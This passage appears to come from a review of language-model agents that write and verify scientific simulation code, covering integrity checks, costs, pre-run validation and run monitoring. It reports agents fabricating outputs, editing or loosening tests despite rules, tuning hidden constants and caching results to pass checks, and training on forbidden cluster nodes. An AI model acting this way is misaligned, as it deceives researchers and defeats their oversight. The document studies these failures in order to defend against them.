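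Islam, Wadekar and Zhou (2026), in *gwBenchmarks*, found a wider range of problems in eight tasks from gravitational-wave astronomy. Two of the 15 agent setups failed basic integrity checks. Among the other 13, they found fabricated outputs, tests on only part of the data, and cases where an agent replaced the required accuracy measure.

**Loosening the test.** *The Verification Horizon* (2026) records a software agent that acknowledged a rule against changing the tests and still wrote a new file into the test folder. A model can also loosen a failing test less visibly, by copying the program's current output into the expected value. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that this can erase the violation the test was meant to detect.

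### Defenses and their limits

Checking the program on cases withheld from the model exposes many hard-coded or tuned results. For 2 cm of lead, the correct transmission is 0.059, but the hard-coded program still prints 0.243, and the program with the factor of 0.275 prints 0.214.

*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can speed up numerical code. With fixed inputs, one program appeared to run 5,309 times faster because it stored an earlier result and returned it again. With new inputs, it ran 20 times faster. The benchmark therefore uses one set of random inputs while the agent works and a secret set for the final grade.

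Withheld cases must vary the input that would expose the error. If the model had put an unexplained factor of 11.35 into the exponent, the program would pass at every thickness and fail only with a different material. Withheld cases also lose their value if the loop uses them for feedback, because each verdict gives the model some information about them. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) reduces this risk by returning the type of failure and the error message but never the reference values or the pass thresholds. But sparse feedback makes repair harder. A loop can give full feedback on one set of cases and reserve another for a single final check.

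The model should not be able to edit the tests, references or tolerances, because it may not follow an instruction to leave them alone. A separate program should also compute the score, as in Islam and colleagues' benchmark.

Protection does not help if the test depends on the code it is checking. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) describes a test of aircraft motion that was supposed to allow a 6 percent deviation. The test accepted a result that was off by 24 percent because it calculated the allowed range using the same function and the same wrong speed as the code under test.

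Developers can look for such gaps by planting errors and seeing whether the checks catch them, though this reveals only the gaps that someone thinks to test. *ASCEND* (2026), a system for running scientific programs on large computers, tested its checker with ten planted defects, and the checker caught six on the first pass. Three of the misses came from mistakes in how the developers had planted the defects. The fourth was a real gap, because a program had switched to lower numerical precision and the checker had widened its tolerance to match. After the developers set the required precision in advance, the checker caught all ten.

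Comparing several outputs makes it harder for one adjustment to satisfy the check, but it is not enough by itself. Nguyen's α matched nine curves because the agent had tuned it on all nine, at a single set of cosmological parameters. Nguyen expects that the patch would have failed at other parameter values, but the project's tests at those values were not what exposed it.

Nguyen recommends an automatic test that sets each tuned coefficient to a limiting value and repeats the comparison. The loop could also ask the model for the physical origin of every new constant. Nguyen's agent answered correctly about α, but only after someone asked.

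## What the loop costs and what it needs

Each turn of the loop requires language-model calls, solver runs, waiting time and often expert time. When the solver finishes in seconds, the model calls account for most of the expense. In long electronic-structure calculations, the solver usually costs far more than the model.

### Model calls

A short script costs cents to generate. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agents that write scripts to compute how structures respond to loads cost $0.012 to $0.025 and take about two minutes per problem. On the hydrogen ignition problem, Sharma and Raman paid $0.07 for Claude Code's failed attempt and $0.25 for Codex's.

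The cost also depends heavily on the choice of model. At November 2025 prices, the tokens that Sharma and Raman's own system used on that problem would have cost about $0.02 with GPT-5 nano and $6.43 with GPT-5 pro.

*EasyFoam* (2026) compares four systems that set up simulations in OpenFOAM, an open-source package for fluid flow. Their average costs ranged from $0.02 to $0.34 per basic task and reached $0.58 on another set of tasks. These averages include unsolved tasks and assume a model priced at $1.20 per million output tokens, compared with $14 for GPT-5.2. For electronic-structure calculations, *TritonDFT* (2026) reports a similar range of $0.01 to $0.44 per request, excluding the solver's costs.

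*CFDLLMBench* (2025) reports that one fluid-simulation system, using GPT-4o at May 2025 prices, cost $0.07 per case without a reviewing agent and $0.28 with one. The repair loop averaged nine rounds, but the cost only quadrupled because most of the extra tokens were input, which is cheaper than output.

With heavier debugging, an experiment can cost several dollars. Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *CodeScientist*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and debug 250 experiments. The average experiment cost $4.23 and took 131 minutes and 15.8 rounds of debugging. Only 41 percent finished successfully, so each successful experiment cost about $10. The experiments tested language-model agents in virtual environments, so these figures do not include the cost of running an expensive physics solver.

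### Solver runs

*MatHarness* (2026) describes a system for long materials studies that used about 970 GPU-hours on 191 electronic-structure runs, including restarts. Its developers estimate that the model calls cost far less, but they can't give a total because they kept no central record of token use.

The two costs can also be similar. *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026) presents a particle-physics calculation that physicists worked on with agents for about two months. Validating the results numerically took 410,000 core-hours, which would cost roughly $6,000 to $20,000 at cloud prices of 1.4 to 4.5 cents per core-hour. All the model calls would cost about the same at list price.

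When the solver is fast, the model takes up most of the loop's time. In one demonstration in *La Agente Óptima* (2026), scripts evaluated 80 candidate porous materials in under five minutes of computing, while the whole agent session lasted 80 minutes and cost $11.44.

### Waiting time and expert hours

The language model can account for much of the running time. In *QuantumMatterExplorer* (2026), a system for studying quantum matter, a locally hosted Qwen model took 61 percent of the running time and the simulations took 38 percent. With GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort, the model's share fell to 29 percent and the whole run took a third as long.

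On a shared cluster, a job may wait in the queue longer than it runs. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a study of neural network training, describes the queue wait as often the longest part of a cycle. Its agent ended its turn after submitting a job, so it used no tokens while waiting. *FermiLink* (2026) uses a separate program to watch the job and call the agent when the job ends, because coding agents may otherwise stop working after submission or check the status too often.

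Loops may also lengthen the queue for other users. On a cluster studied in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026), people who ran coding agents made up 19.5 percent of users but accounted for 55.8 percent of jobs and 42.7 percent of GPU-hours. Heavy users may be more likely to adopt agents, so these shares do not measure how much load the agents added.

Expert time is harder to price, but it can easily exceed the model bill. At an assumed $100 an hour, one hour of review costs as much as 24 of Jansen and colleagues' experiments. Outside reviewers who read the generated papers accepted 13 of their system's 19 proposed discoveries, but a member of the team rejected seven of those 13 after examining the code and logs and repeating the experiments with more samples. One program built a graph to guide an agent, then picked actions at random without using it. Jansen and colleagues call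 such errors "difficult and laborious to detect".

Reusing one reviewed case for many runs reduces the preparation time per result. *A Case-Bundle Operating Model for Coding Agents in OpenFOAM-Based CFD* (2026) describes engineers who worked closely with an agent to build and review one simulation of an injector, then replayed it for 140 injector shapes. A hypothetical 14 hours of preparation would average six minutes per shape.

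### When a check before the run pays

A check before the run saves money when it prevents a run that would have been wasted. Let r be the share of programs with an error that the check could find, d the share of those errors that it does find, and R the cost of a run. On average, the check then saves r × d × R per program, so it pays when its own cost c satisfies

c < r × d × R

Suppose 30 percent of programs contain such an error, the check finds 90 percent of those errors, and a run costs $40 (20 GPU hours at an assumed $2 an hour). The limit on the check's cost is then 0.3 × 0.9 × $40 = $10.80. A rule-based check that takes a second of computing costs far less, as do most of the model calls priced above.

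False alarms lower the limit. If the check wrongly flags a share f of the other programs, and each false alarm costs F to clear up, the condition becomes

c < r × d × R − (1 − r) × f × F

With f = 0.1 and F = $20, false alarms cost 0.7 × 0.1 × $20 = $1.40 per program, and the limit falls to $9.40. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on one of Jin and Chen's task sets was about 37 percent. At that rate, and with $40 of expert time per false alarm, the limit would be 44 cents. The loss is larger if the model responds to a false alarm by breaking correct code.

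R should include only the computing time the solver uses before the error appears. A malformed file may stop the solver within seconds, so catching it earlier saves little. The rule also assumes that the run would have exposed the error. If it would not, the check prevents a wrong result, which can do much more harm than a wasted run.

When a solver is very fast, running the code is often cheaper than having a model review it. *PDE-Agents* (2026) reports 1,369 simulations that took an average of 2.49 seconds. On one processor core at 4.5 cents an hour, a run of that length costs about 0.003 cents. A one-cent model review would cost about 300 times as much, so it would be worthwhile only for errors that the run does not reveal.

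### LatticeMind's contract

Electronic-structure calculations are worth checking before they run, because each run takes a lot of computing time and often depends on the output of an earlier one. *LatticeMind* (Vegh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that prepares these calculations for the solver RESCU and checks them before the solver starts.

A typical request is for a material's density of states, the number of electron states at each energy. The first stage of the calculation computes and saves the electron density, and the second reads the saved file. If a model points the second stage to an unrelated density file, the solver may still run and return a wrong answer.

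To prevent this, a supervising agent first writes a *workflow contract* that lists the stages, the files each stage must produce or read, the links between stages, and the checks that must pass before each action. Other agents choose the settings, build the atomic structure and write the input files. Fixed rules then check the finished project against the contract and RESCU's requirements, such as permitted fields, value types, file paths and simple limits on the geometry.

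If a check fails, the system sends the specific error to the agent that wrote the faulty file. It allows up to three rounds of repair, and if the project still fails, the solver never starts.

Vegh and colleagues tested the system on 44 tasks with each of three models (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6), for 132 runs. All 132 reached the reference values, which came from the Materials Project or the literature. In 119 runs the first plan passed the checks, and the other 13 needed one repair. The agents never saw the reference values, which a separate script used only for scoring.

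Vegh and colleagues removed each part in turn to find out which ones mattered. They used GPT-5.4 mini on 23 of the harder tasks, with three attempts at each.

| Version | Runs that matched the references |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 69 of 69 (100%) |
| No workflow contract | 60 of 69 (87%) |
| No solver documentation | 58 of 69 (84%) |
| Checks before the run, but no repair | 55 of 69 (80%) |
| Repair only after a failed run | 49 of 69 (71%) |
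| No checks before the run | 40 of 69 (58%) |
| Model with documentation only | 1 of 69 (1%) |
| Model alone | 0 of 69 |

The version that repaired code only after a failed run also used about twice as many tokens per success (102,000 compared with 49,000). This is good evidence for checking the files and their links before a compute-heavy run.

The loop that Vegh and colleagues tested reacted only when a run failed and did not compare results with references. It attempted a repair in 14 runs and succeeded in five. The nine unsuccessful repairs were among its 20 final failures, so the other 11 apparently never triggered a repair. A loop with a reference check could have detected a wrong value in a completed run and given the model another turn, but that version is untested and its success rate is unknown.

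The team also has a stake in the solver. Four of the six authors work at Nanoacademic Technologies, the company that makes RESCU, and another, Hong Guo, helped create the solver. The team built the benchmark by modifying RESCU's tutorials, examples and workflow templates. The system also solved all 19 tasks in a smaller test with VASP, a widely used solver from a different group, which makes it less likely that the result depends on RESCU.

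The checks led to a repair in about 10 percent of the 132 runs. If each repair prevented a wasted run, the break-even point for a check was about a tenth of the computing time of a run. The original inputs were faulty more often than this, because an automatic cleanup had already raised the proportion that obeyed RESCU's input rules from 37.9 to 84.1 percent.

### Stopping a doomed run

Some errors appear only after the solver starts, but a monitor can still save the time left in the run. If a 20-hour simulation begins to diverge in the third hour and nobody checks until the end, it wastes 17 hours.

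*Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes EmbodiedAct, a system that connects a language model to the engineering software MATLAB. During a simulation, MATLAB continuously sends messages, warnings and intermediate values to a monitor, which classifies the run as normal, risky or failed. If a value becomes infinite or an oscillation keeps growing, the monitor can stop the run and have the language model repair that step. After the run, another component compares the result with the requirements and can change the overall plan.

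On 45 engineering design tasks, EmbodiedAct with GPT-5.2 averaged 70.6 out of 100. Its score fell to 65.0 without the component that judges finished runs and to 56.5 without the monitor. An ordinary agent that saw the output only after each run scored 55.4. However, removing the monitor also removed the immediate repairs, so the 14.1-point drop does not isolate the benefit of watching the run. The scores measure design quality, not how much computing time the monitor saved.

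*AutoDFT* (2026) reports computing time for two versions of its system on 34 electronic-structure tasks with VASP. The version that followed fixed rules and made no model calls used 1,582.8 GPU-hours and solved 23 tasks, or 69 GPU-hours per solved task. The full system, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked for problems during each run and started recovery before the time limit. It used 494.4 GPU-hours and solved 29 tasks, or 17 GPU-hours per solved task. This comparison also does not separate the effects of monitoring and repair.

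A model doesn't have to monitor a simulation continuously. In the molecular simulations described in *Agent-MD* (2026), fixed rules monitored the runs and would have called a model only for unusual states. The production stage needed no model calls, though the researcher had to define or approve the rules first.

A monitor can raise false alarms, since some correct simulations oscillate before they settle. It also does not catch any silent error that leaves the run stable, such as the missing density in the lead example.

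### From cheap checks to expensive ones

A loop can save most of its solver time by starting with the checks that need none. *Deploying Frontier Agentic Technology in MOOSEnger, a Multiphysics-Capable AI Assistant* (2026) describes a sequence for MOOSE input files:

1. Check the structure of the file, including brackets and duplicate blocks.
2. Confirm that the installed software recognizes the names of all blocks, objects and parameters.
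3. Have MOOSE check the input without running the simulation.
4. Build only the mesh.
5. Do a short test run.
6. Run the full simulation.

The agent can optionally use the last three steps when the user asks for a run. To check the physics as well, a loop can compare the equations and values with the specification after step 2, run special cases with known answers at step 5, and apply limit and reference checks after step 6.

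Convergence tests usually come last because they require additional full runs. In a three-dimensional simulation, halving the grid spacing produces eight times as many cells. If the time step must also halve, the new run takes about 16 times as much computation.

When checks work independently and can run in either order, the one with the lowest cost per program stopped should go first, even if another check is cheaper to run. Suppose check A costs $1 per program and stops 10 percent of programs, while check B costs $2 and stops 40 percent. Running A first costs an average of $1 + 0.9 × $2 = $2.80 per program, while running B first costs $2 + 0.6 × $1 = $2.60.

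### What a working loop requires

People have to supply or approve most of what the loop depends on.

| Requirement | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Correct specification | The user, or a model whose draft the user has checked |
| Suitable yardstick | An expert in the field |
| Tolerances fixed beforehand | The same expert, from the known uncertainties |
| Sandbox | The loop's developer or the computing center |
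| Run budget and stopping rule | Whoever pays for the computing |
| Stored records | The controlling program |
| Judgment where no check applies | An expert in the field |

**Specification.** Song and Liu found that an accurate comparison with a wrong specification can make code worse. Writing a good specification can take considerable expertise. Baresi and colleagues note that the prompt may need precise step-by-step instructions for the most complex problems in Q-SAGE. In LatticeMind's largest application, a study of a light-driven catalyst, experts designed the scientific procedure and the system turned it into 23 input files.

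The expert has to choose the reference and set the tolerance before seeing the model's result. Baresi and colleagues point out that setting the tolerance requires knowledge of the field.

**Sandbox.** Instructions alone do not keep an agent within its limits. In the neural-network project, the research brief prohibited training on the cluster's shared login computers, but the agent trained there anyway. The developers then added a script that blocked training commands on those computers. LatticeMind runs its generated analysis scripts without network access and lets them write only to approved folders.

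**Budget and stopping rule.** *MorpheusAI* (2026), a paper on agents that build models of living tissue, limited each run to four hours and each simulation to 60 minutes. The system refused new simulations in the last ten minutes of a run so that the agent could inspect its results and finish. Only 4 of 225 runs with GPT-6.1 Sol reached the time limit. A run could be restarted if the sandbox failed or a service quota ran out, but not if an input file was invalid or a simulation failed.

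A budget needs limits on time and debugging rounds as well as spending. Jansen and colleagues allowed each experiment $10, six hours and 25 rounds of debugging. No experiment reached the spending limit, but 32 percent ran out of rounds and 18 percent ran out of time.

**Records.** The controlling program should save the code, output, verdict and resource use of every turn, along with the model and solver versions. Without a record of the failed attempts, a reader can't tell whether a program passed on its first comparison or its twentieth. The missing token record in MatHarness shows that resource use is also hard to reconstruct afterward.

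**Expert judgment.** Vegh and colleagues leave the physical validity of a calculation to convergence tests and expert review, because their checks mainly cover the files and the links between them. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent may find a design that meets every requirement only because of a flaw in the simulator. An expert also has to decide whether the specified quantity is the one the user needs, as with the narrow and wide beams in the lead example.
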